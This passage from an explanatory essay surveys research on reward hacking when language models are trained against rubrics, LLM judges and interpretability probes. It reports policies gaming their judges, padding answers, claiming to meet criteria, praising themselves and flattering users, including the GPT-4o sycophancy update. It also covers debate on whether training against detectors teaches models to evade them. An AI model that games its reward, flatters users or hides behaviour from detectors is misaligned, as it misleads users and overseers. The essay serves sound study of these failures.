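If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent. A credit counts as rejected only if every panel member rejects it, which keeps the rate conservative.

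| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 83%, 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92%, 92% | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, the panel rejected almost two-thirds of the new credits. The rejection rate rose similarly, by about 25 points, for the larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The weak judge's own scores kept rising until the end of training or very close to it, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen no reason to stop.

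The exploitation rate is a share, so it can also rise when real improvements run out and only false ones remain. The medical policies' scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, are separate evidence that the answers got worse. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter, which its own scores don't support). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

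The amount of exploitation that remained under the strong judge is less certain. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had marked, the strong judge agreed with the experts about as often as the panel members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by kind of mistake. The table illustrates each kind with an invented criterion: "Advises stopping ibuprofen and explains that it can raise blood pressure."

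| Mistake | Share of cases | An answer the judge might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | "Stop taking ibuprofen." |
| Treating something unstated as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | "Some painkillers are a bad idea with your blood pressure." |
| Accepting a related idea, or merely the right topic | 29.4% | "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach." |

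The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Unlike site owners, who had to adapt to each repair to the ranking, these policies were trained against a judge that never changed, and they produced more of what already worked.

When the researchers put the rubric in the prompt, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel, while the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without seeing the rubric. The model could already write answers that met most of the criteria when it was shown them, and training taught it only a small part of how to do so without them.

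This gave them a way to detect stalled progress without the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference shrank while the panel's scores improved and stopped shrinking at about the time the scores peaked.

### Answers that meet the criteria but get worse

The second problem remained even when the judging was good. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model to the medical policy trained with the strong judge on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 percent without it.

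| Average rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, probably because about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy's score on the criteria for including content rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, with the largest gain on safety disclaimers. Its score on the criteria for avoiding errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

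Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine each require a fact, and the tenth requires that the answer contain no false statements. A short, accurate answer with four of the facts scores 5/10, while a long answer with seven of the facts and two false statements scores 7/10. Adding a third false statement doesn't lower the score, because the answer has already failed the tenth criterion.

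Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall, so a patient reading one would still see more mistakes. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher share of them.

These answers resemble web pages padded to cover every possible query, and the long, repetitive pages that Bevendorff and colleagues found near the top of product searches. As with BM25, repetition soon stops raising the score, because a judge credits each criterion only once. An answer scores higher by covering more criteria, and these medical rubrics had about 26 per prompt.

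The judges' preference for the untrained model depends partly on their instructions. They had no rubric for each prompt, but they were told to pay special attention to false claims and to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. Judges with different instructions might have minded the length less. The researchers trained each policy only once and didn't test whether changing the balance of a rubric would change the result.

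*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) removes the doubt about single training runs by repeating them. In its experiments on clinical consultation, training raised scores for coverage and lowered scores on physicians' criteria for an appropriate answer. This happened at both model sizes and in every repetition. The same model graded both sets of criteria, so the gap came from the criteria rather than from a difference between graders. Two judges from other model families also compared the answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in nearly all.

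HealthBench's own rubrics put more weight, about 22 percent, on avoiding errors and unwanted content. On HealthBench's prompts, the policy's overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts, but it fell even though the policy's HealthBench score rose. A rising HealthBench score therefore doesn't prove that a policy's answers improved, although the late decline under the weak judge is still a bad sign.

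### Biases planted in the judge

A policy can also try to persuade the judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt asked for, and the judge could still score them highly. Late in training, all eight answers received full marks on 41 percent of prompts. The usual algorithm learns by comparing answers to the same prompt, so the rubric no longer provided a training signal on those prompts. Any other term in the reward, such as a length penalty, would then determine which answers training favoured.

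An ordinary judge has many such weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has found or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the weaknesses themselves, in a setup called CHERRL. One judge scores an answer against the rubric as usual. A second judge checks only for a chosen trait, such as praise of the answer itself, and adds a bonus if it finds one:

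$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the trait is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers can track the rubric score and the bonus separately, but the policy receives only the total.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and on instruction following, with four different traits for each. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The researchers consider hacking to have started at the step when the reward has diverged from the rubric score and the trait has become common among high-scoring answers.

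| Trait that earned the bonus | Task | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Medical | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| A fixed format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

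The odds ratio shows whether good answers had the trait more often than bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 30 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad answers have a trait, the ratio is (0.3/0.7)/(0.2/0.8) = 1.7. A ratio of 1 means no association.

On each task, the policy first exploited the traits with the highest odds ratios, and the order stayed the same when the researchers made the bonus smaller or larger. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces whole answers, so a trait common in good answers spreads with them until the policy produces it often enough for the bonus to take effect. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the rubric score worked against it at first. None of the ratios is much above 1, so the results mainly show that the policy finds traits unrelated to quality early and traits of bad answers late.

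Once hacking started, the frequency of most traits rose by at least 40 percent over the next 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained model to use it, the model succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other traits. A larger bonus didn't make the format spread faster, which suggests that the limit was the policy's ability to produce it.

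Self-praise, the last trait to be exploited, did the most damage. The untrained model scored 42.8 on the medical benchmark and 31.7 on the instruction benchmark, and training without a bonus raised these scores to 47.4 and 33.3. Self-praise left the policy well below the untrained model on both. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark of chat ability, barely reflected the harm in several of the runs, perhaps because the model that grades it gives higher scores to responses with some of the same traits.

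The policy didn't hack the reward in two settings (blessings in instruction following and the fixed format in medical answers), possibly because it needed more time to come across the trait. So the experiments don't show that these biases are safe. Real biases may also be weaker than a bonus of 0.5 and harder to define than the presence of certain words.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to look for hacking in the training logs. They gave it the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted trait or the separate rubric scores. Its estimate of when hacking began was off by 20 steps on average, though it was 82 steps late for the fixed format.

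### Rewards from internal features

*Features as Rewards* reports the best-known positive result for a reward that reads internal activity. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to train Gemma 3 to correct its own false statements, and the full system made 58 percent fewer of them than the original model. The trained policy was responsible for a small part of that by itself. For every 100 false claims in the original model's answers:

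- the trained policy avoided 10 without any help;
- another 35 disappeared because the system inserted corrections while the policy was still writing, which made later errors less likely;
- the corrections themselves resolved 13.

The 58 percent reduction in false claims depends partly on generating 32 candidate corrections for each suspicious claim and using the probes to choose among them. With the same detector and its own corrections inserted into the text, the untrained model reduced false claims by about 31 percent, so more than half of the 58 percent reduction was possible without training on the probes' scores.

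The researchers checked whether the policy had exploited the reward, for instance by making fewer claims. Its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred its answers in 50.9 percent of 1,000 comparisons, so their general quality seems unchanged. However, Gemini had also supplied the labels for training the probes and counted the false claims at the end. The researchers checked samples by hand, but a mistake that Gemini made consistently could raise both the reward and the final result.

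A student project at Stanford, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), had the opposite outcome. It used puzzles in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, so a program can check every answer exactly. The project's probe read the model's activity at the end of its reasoning. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the probe scored the correct one higher about 98 percent of the time.

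When the probe's score was the only reward, it rose from 0.45 to 0.99 in 100 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 57 to 32 percent. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, accuracy fell from 30 to 17 percent. Training that earlier version against the exact checker for the same number of steps had roughly doubled its accuracy.

The probe had learned to recognize the style of correct solutions. Phrases such as "step by step" and "verified" were more common in correct solutions than in wrong ones, and the probe had no examples that separated the style from the arithmetic. After the second run, every solution contained at least three of seven such markers, compared with 15 percent after training with the exact checker. The markers were then almost useless for judging whether an answer was right. Publishers likewise learned to add outward signs of quality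 after Panda.

Using the same probe to choose the highest-scoring of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 55 to 67 percent when the policy wasn't training on it. Multiplying the probe's score by the exact checker's score also prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then receive at most a tenth of the full reward.

Several differences could explain why Goodfire's policy didn't collapse. Goodfire's model was 24 times larger, and its reward also included a judge's scores for legibility and relevance. Goodfire ran its reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whereas Yeung and Ramaswamy regularly updated their copy to match the policy. But even with a frozen copy, a policy can still learn to write text that the probe scores highly, which is mainly how the policy in the student project exploited its reward.

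Choosing among a model's outputs by reward can also expose a bad reward, without any training. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested sparse autoencoder features that were associated with success in a pilot study, using a model that controls a simulated robot. The model proposed several short sequences of movements, and the robot carried out the one with the highest feature score. These sequences scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four trials, no better than with random choices. The model's normal method succeeded in all four trials, and the researchers' own version of that method succeeded in three.

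With four trials, a difference of two could easily be luck. The study shows that researchers can raise a readable score substantially without visible benefit, but it can't show what a policy would learn from such a reward.

### Does training on a detector spoil it?

Some safety researchers object to this approach regardless of its results on a particular task. Developers would like to use interpretability to check whether a finished model is deceptive, and training against a detector may make the detector useless for that. The forum post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* relates Goodfire's plans to what critics call "The Most Forbidden Technique". The critics argue that optimizing against an interpretability method eventually degrades it.

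Suppose a model makes 100 false statements and a probe detects 80 of them. After training, the probe detects only 20. The model may now make 25 false statements, with the probe still catching 80 percent of them, or it may still make 100, with the probe catching only 20 percent. The probe's count is the same in both cases, so the developer needs another detection method that was not used in training.

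Goodfire answers the objection in its summary of *Features as Rewards*. The probes run on a frozen copy of the model, and the training algorithm gets only their scores, so the algorithm can't work backwards through a probe to find the change in activity that would fool it. Goodfire argues that this made changing the policy's behaviour easier than evading the probes. As evidence, it reports that the reward probes picked out good corrections equally well on the original model and the trained policy. Goodfire calls this "only a first data point", and the paper acknowledges that more training could change the result.

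This evidence answers part of the objection, because these probes could still judge corrections after about 360 training steps. It doesn't show that a probe for deception would still work after such training, or that a policy would stay honest if evading the probe were easier than behaving well.

*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, another forum post, defends the research without endorsing its use in the most advanced models. The post argues that all training optimizes some proxy, and that only experiments can show whether internal activity is a worse proxy than behaviour. Retraining the probe every hundred steps or so is a greater risk, according to the post. A policy can escape a fixed probe by moving the information elsewhere, where a new probe could find it. If developers keep finding it and training against it, the policy may learn to represent the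 information in a form that no simple probe can read.

In the replies, one commenter points out that an ordinary reward model is much like a probe, since it is a linear layer on a language model's final hidden state. Developers have trained against such models for years without obviously ruining interpretability. Critics reply that the order of checks matters. If a policy learns to hide bad behaviour, developers can still examine its written reasoning, and if that becomes unreliable, they can examine its internal activity. If they also train on that activity, they may have nothing left to check. Critics also expect companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes harm.

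### Readable and opaque rewards compared

Some researchers treat readability itself as a protection against reward hacking. *CDRRM* (2026) says that optimizing an opaque reward function "inherently predisposes the model to reward hacking", and proposes rubrics as a transparent alternative. *Open Rubric System* (2026) claims only that editable principles complement ordinary reward models, which compress many kinds of preference into one number.

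Testing the stronger claim would require training two copies of a policy, one against a readable reward and one against an ordinary reward model. Both rewards should come from the same preference data, and both policies should end up equally far from the starting model. An independent judge would then compare the two policies' answers. No one appears to have published this experiment.

Go and colleagues built a reward model from 13 named features and reported that it was more robust to over-optimization than ordinary reward models. But they used it only to pick the best response from a batch, which puts less pressure on a reward than training a policy does.

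In a small experiment, *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* trained a model with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics problems for 100 steps with three different rewards. Rewarding only correct answers gave 74 percent accuracy, and adding 20 sparse autoencoder features to that reward gave 76 percent. Instead adding a single unnamed direction in the model's activity, which had predicted correct answers almost as well as the features, gave accuracy 11 points lower than adding the features. The paper attributes this to the direction mixing correctness with length, style and difficulty, all of which training amplified.

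That result favours separating a model's activity into features, but it is weak evidence. The author ran each version once and tested it on 100 problems, so chance could account for much of the gap. The direction also came from a different layer. And the author chose features by whether they were more active on correct or wrong answers, not by their names, so the experiment tested the separation more than the readability.

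Rubrics seem to follow the usual pattern of over-optimization. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested policies on prompts outside the area they had trained on. Quality first rose and then declined, as Gao and colleagues had found with ordinary reward models.

Readable rubrics did make the failures easier to trace. Mahmoud and colleagues could list every criterion the judge had wrongly credited and see what kind of mistake each one was. With an ordinary reward model, they would have seen its score rise while the panel's didn't, but had no criteria to compare. They found the imbalance in the rubrics by sorting the criteria and adding up their weights, which a developer could do before training begins.

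## Can editing the reward keep up with the policy?

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics put little weight on avoiding errors. A developer can change such weights in minutes, but how long the change would help is less clear, because repairs in search, such as Panda, often moved manipulation to another feature. Researchers have tried several kinds of repair on rewards, and most helped, though often modestly. The hardest fault to repair is a reward's failure to measure a quality at all.

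### Features the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens to such a quality under optimization. Their model has four main assumptions:

- People care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point, raising one attribute means lowering another.
- The reward counts only some of the attributes.
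- The optimizer continues until the reward is as high as it can get.

If this process settles down, every omitted attribute provably ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it a little and use the freed resources for something that increases the reward.

Suppose a medical answer has 100 words to divide between explaining a treatment and its risks. With $a$ words on the treatment and $b$ on the risks, the answer's true value is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so each extra word on a topic adds less than the one before. The table shows what a policy would write under five rewards.

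| Reward | Words on treatment | Words on risks | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| $\sqrt{a} + 0.5\sqrt{b}$ | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| $\sqrt{a} + 0.1\sqrt{b}$ | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| $\sqrt{a}$ | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| $a + 0.5\,b$ | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Giving the risks half their proper weight loses 5 percent of the value, while leaving them out loses 29 percent. The loss from a wrong weight is small only because the reward uses square roots. In the last row, the risks again have half the weight of the treatment, but the reward is linear. A word on the treatment then always adds twice as much reward as a word on the risks, so the policy never mentions the risks.

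In this example the loss can't exceed 4.1, because an answer can do no worse than leave out the risks entirely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. An attribute omitted from the reward must be able to fall far enough, and changing the attributes far enough in any direction must lead to an outcome that is impossible or very bad. For instance, the harm from dangerous advice can far outweigh the benefit of the rest of an answer.

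The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the omitted attribute may already be near its minimum. An answer that starts with only 20 words on each topic is worth 8.9, and rewarding the treatment alone would still raise its value to 10. The condition for unlimited loss also excludes cases where losses are limited, although proxies fail in those cases too. Under Neth's simpler test, optimizing the proxy will eventually make things worse than they were at the start if some omitted feature matters so much that every outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. In the example, this is true of any answer that starts with a value above 10.

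### Changing the reward in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose to keep updating the reward. At each update, the developer estimates how much true value a small increase in each attribute would add for the resources it uses, and rewards the attributes that would add the most. Near the current state, pursuing this reward is certain to increase true value as long as the optimizer doesn't waste resources. The developer has to choose which attributes to reward again before the optimizer moves too far from that state.

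Suppose the answer starts with 20 words on the treatment and 80 on the risks, and its value is 13.4. Moving one word from the risks to the treatment adds about 0.11 to the value and subtracts about 0.06, so the developer rewards only the treatment. The value rises to 14.1 when each topic has 50 words. If the developer doesn't update the reward until the treatment has 80 words and the risks have 20, the value has fallen back to 13.4. If the developer never updates it, all 100 words end up on the treatment and the value falls to 10.

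*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward design to writing business contracts, which can't cover every situation either. The parties sometimes leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more.

Neth objects that a developer who could measure every attribute and its effect on true value would hardly need a proxy. A more modest strategy is to stop training when true value starts to fall, and then look for a better reward. But the developer still has to notice the fall, and the reward may keep rising while true value falls. *Rubric Dropout* checked for this with a stronger judge than the one used in training. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so it ran only every 20 steps.

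### Corrections for length

Length is one of the easiest unwanted features to correct because a program can measure it exactly. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between the lengths of 4,000 responses and their scores from an ordinary reward model. The same year, Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported in *A Long Way to Go* that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement that policies got from RLHF.

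The simplest correction for length bias subtracts a fixed amount for each word. *CoLD* (2025), which deals with the same bias in rewards for mathematical reasoning, lists several alternatives, including subtracting the average score of responses of similar length. Suppose a 300-word answer scores 7.0 and answers of similar length average 6.5, while a 100-word answer scores 5.5 and answers of similar length average 4.5. After the correction, the long answer scores 0.5 and the short one scores 1.0, so the short one ranks higher.

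A fixed penalty per word is accurate only if the reward model's bias grows linearly with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a small model to learn how the bias changes with length, and reports better results on several benchmarks. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains the reward model to rely less on length. Policies trained with that reward model did better than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. In a separate test with 50 responses per prompt, stronger settings of the method ranked shorter responses higher.

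These corrections can also remove credit that an answer deserves. If difficult questions need long answers, and those answers are better, subtracting the average reward for their length removes part of the reward for quality. Correcting for length also doesn't stop headings, flattery or other traits from raising the score.

Answer length distorts the tests of policies as well as their training. Dubois and colleagues (2024) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers. Telling one of the models being tested to be more or less wordy moved its win rate between 22.9 and 64.3 percent. Adjusting for length narrowed that range to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent.

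### Rewards that level off

In the medical example, a reward with flattening curves did far less damage with a wrong weight than a straight-line reward did. Zihao Wang and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to reward models in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They subtract a reference score $r_{\text{ref}}$ from a response's score $r$ and then transform the difference:

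$$\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

An extra point counts almost in full when a response is far below the reference score, but adds almost nothing once the response is well above it. Adding up several transformed scores therefore favours responses that do reasonably well on all of them, as this invented example shows.

| Response | Helpfulness above reference | Harmlessness above reference | Plain sum | Sum after transformation |
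|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very helpful, slightly harmful | 6 | −1 | 5 | −1.32 |
| Fairly good at both | 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.25 |

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu et al., 2025) uses the sigmoid itself, as Google's engineers often do. It reports that the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval was at least 5 percentage points higher than those of competing methods, and that the policy resisted reward hacking through two full passes over the training data.

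As with BM25, responses near the ceiling get almost the same reward. When a developer applies the curve to a single total score, the order of the responses stays the same, so a bad response that scored above a good one still will.

The training algorithm can also undo some of the flattening. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many of the rubric experiments use, takes a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, rewards of 0.990 and 0.995 become −1 and +1, as would rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. Flattening each component before adding them up avoids part of this problem, because it still limits how much one component can outweigh another.

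### Rubrics revised during training

A better curve can't reward a quality that no criterion mentions. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for missing criteria while the policy is training. Their method, OnlineRubrics, works as follows for each prompt:

1. The current policy and an earlier version of it each write eight answers.
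2. A language model compares the answers in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new criteria with weights.
3. The system merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the answers against the extended rubric, and the policy updates.

In one example, a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same full marks as one that doesn't, but comparing the two answers can reveal the padding.

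Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead a single training step:

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le G\,\lVert w_{\text{missing}} \rVert_1$$

Here $g$ is the average direction in which each reward pushes the policy, $G$ depends on the policy, and the last term is the total weight of the missing criteria. Halving the missing weight halves the limit. The proof assumes that the existing criteria have the right weights and that the judge grades them correctly. It does not show where thousands of slightly wrong steps will lead.

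The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human-written rubrics for general and scientific questions. Adding criteria during training improved results by up to 8 percent over leaving the rubrics unchanged. But comparing answers reveals only their differences, so if both versions of the policy leave out the same warning, the comparison gives no reason to add a criterion for it. The language model is also instructed not to add criteria from its own knowledge, which prevents invented requirements but leaves shared omissions uncorrected.

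*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises existing criteria instead. Fan and Yoon first tested how much a judge's decision depends on an answer's content. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the relevant criterion from 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82 percent of the answers it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 70 percent of those it had credited.

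MetaRubric's judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer with 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 earns 0.1. After each stage of training, the system raises the weights of the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often, within limits that stop an optional criterion from outranking an essential one. It also rewrites vague criteria, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The system keeps a rewrite only if it brings the scores closer to those of a reference panel and a separate review finds that the original requirement hasn't changed.

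The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

| Model | GRPO with a fixed judge | Best of three other algorithms | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

MetaRubric beat GRPO by 6 to 20 points but beat the best alternative algorithm by less than 2, so a developer could have gotten most of the gain without revising any criteria. Fan and Yoon also ran each version only once.

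A fresh copy of Qwen3-4B, trained on the final version of the rubrics with no further revisions, scored 9.0 on the hardest HealthBench prompts, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. The policy that had trained while the rubrics changed scored 13.0, and one trained with ordinary GRPO scored 10.6. The revisions may have addressed the mistakes that one policy was making at the time, without making the rubrics better in general. If so, a developer would have to repeat the process for every new policy.

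The revisions also make the reward harder for people to follow. MetaRubric rewrote 4,727 of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria, and few developers would read that many changes. Shan and Shao warn that revising a rubric and a policy together can create feedback loops, in which the criteria drift and depend increasingly on the model that evaluates them. MetaRubric requires revisions to keep the original requirements, which guards against drift but also prevents the system from adding a quality the rubric left out.

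### Attacking a rubric before training

OnlineRubrics and MetaRubric find a rubric's faults only once a policy is training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a new rubric before any policy trains on it, by having a language model try to write answers that meet every criterion but have a serious defect. If a rubric asks only for the capital of France, an answer could name Paris, place it in Asia and still get full marks.

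When a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. A reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds but stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

Across nine test sets, the resulting rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 per rubric on one benchmark. When the attacker only described possible defects, without writing an answer that had them, accuracy was 71.7 percent, so asking a model to criticize its own rubric was a poor substitute for an actual attack.

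Yang and colleagues also trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. The table shows their win rates on AlpacaEval after adjusting for length.

| Policy | Before training | Rubrics written in one go | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

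The advantage was smallest for the policy that started strongest, and that 0.3-point difference could easily be chance. The researchers see the length-adjusted results as indirect evidence that the policies hacked their rewards less. But an attacker with seven attempts per rubric will probably miss loopholes that a policy finds over thousands of answers. The method also needs many model calls for each rubric, and if the judge wrongly confirms a defect, the repair can make the rubric worse.

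### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* keeps every criterion as written but ignores a random share at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same subset, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is left out.

In strategic classification, a partly random rule can discourage gaming by lowering its expected payoff. Rubric dropout mostly makes the reward for gaming more variable, since on average answers score about the same relative to each other. The researchers suggest that this noise stops the policy from relying on any one criterion, but they haven't established that this is why the method works.

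The table shows a stronger judge's scores for policies with 8 billion parameters on prompts outside their training data. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Best score, medicine | Late score, medicine | Best score, science | Late score, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would give a better policy than training to the end with dropout, so dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop. The gains were less consistent in smaller models. Leaving out 60 percent of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results late in training than using them all, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

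Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria reward the same thing and each independently has a 50 percent chance of being absent, there is only a 12.5 percent chance that all three are absent. Treating them as one block raises that chance to 50 percent, and doing so improved results in both subjects at every model size.

The researchers also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differed most. The late medical score fell to 27.0, lower than with no repair. They suspect the policy was learning to exploit these criteria, so the extra weight made exploitation more rewarding. Someone who edits weights by hand to emphasize the most informative criteria could make the same mistake.

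### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to repair a mixture of rewards after releasing the resulting policy. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Like clicks in search, the ratings record an immediate reaction, and they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its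 first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Results on OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive trial, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to revealing their flaws.

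The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when other results look good.

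Finding the cause was harder than undoing the update. OpenAI knew which signals it had added, but a week later it could say only that each change "may have played a part". The changes had seemed beneficial individually but had apparently caused the problem together.

Suppose the old reward scores a frank answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each shift the balance towards flattery by 0.12. With either signal alone, the frank answer still leads by 0.08, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. Testing each signal separately would not reveal the problem, and removing either one would fix it, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it.

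A developer can compare two answers signal by signal, much as a Google engineer compares two pages. But the comparison shows only how the reward scores those two answers, while a trained policy's behaviour depends on all the answers it produced during training. To measure the effect of each change, the developer would have to retrain the model with different combinations of changes. Three changes have eight combinations, and ten have 1,024. Restoring the old model took much less work, but it also undid whatever the update had improved.

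## Where does the comparison with search break down?

A site owner and a policy both respond to a score, but they learn about it in very different ways. A developer also has powers over a policy that no search engine has over websites. Some of these differences make a flawed reward easier to exploit than a flawed ranker, while others make the damage easier to limit or undo.

### A score for every attempt

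An SEO agency may wait weeks to see how its edits affect a page's ranking, and it never sees a score. In training, every response gets a score almost immediately. The medical policies in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* made five passes through about 12,500 prompts. The training algorithm compares at least two answers per prompt, so each run used at least 125,000 scores. A small scoring advantage can therefore influence a policy even if noise would hide it in search rankings.

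Secrecy therefore protects a reward much less than it protects a ranker. A site owner who doesn't know a feature's curve has to guess at it, while a policy is trained on scores that reflect the curve. The medical policies never saw their rubrics during training and exploited them anyway. The leaks at Yandex and Google thus provide little evidence about rewards, whether or not they helped spammers.

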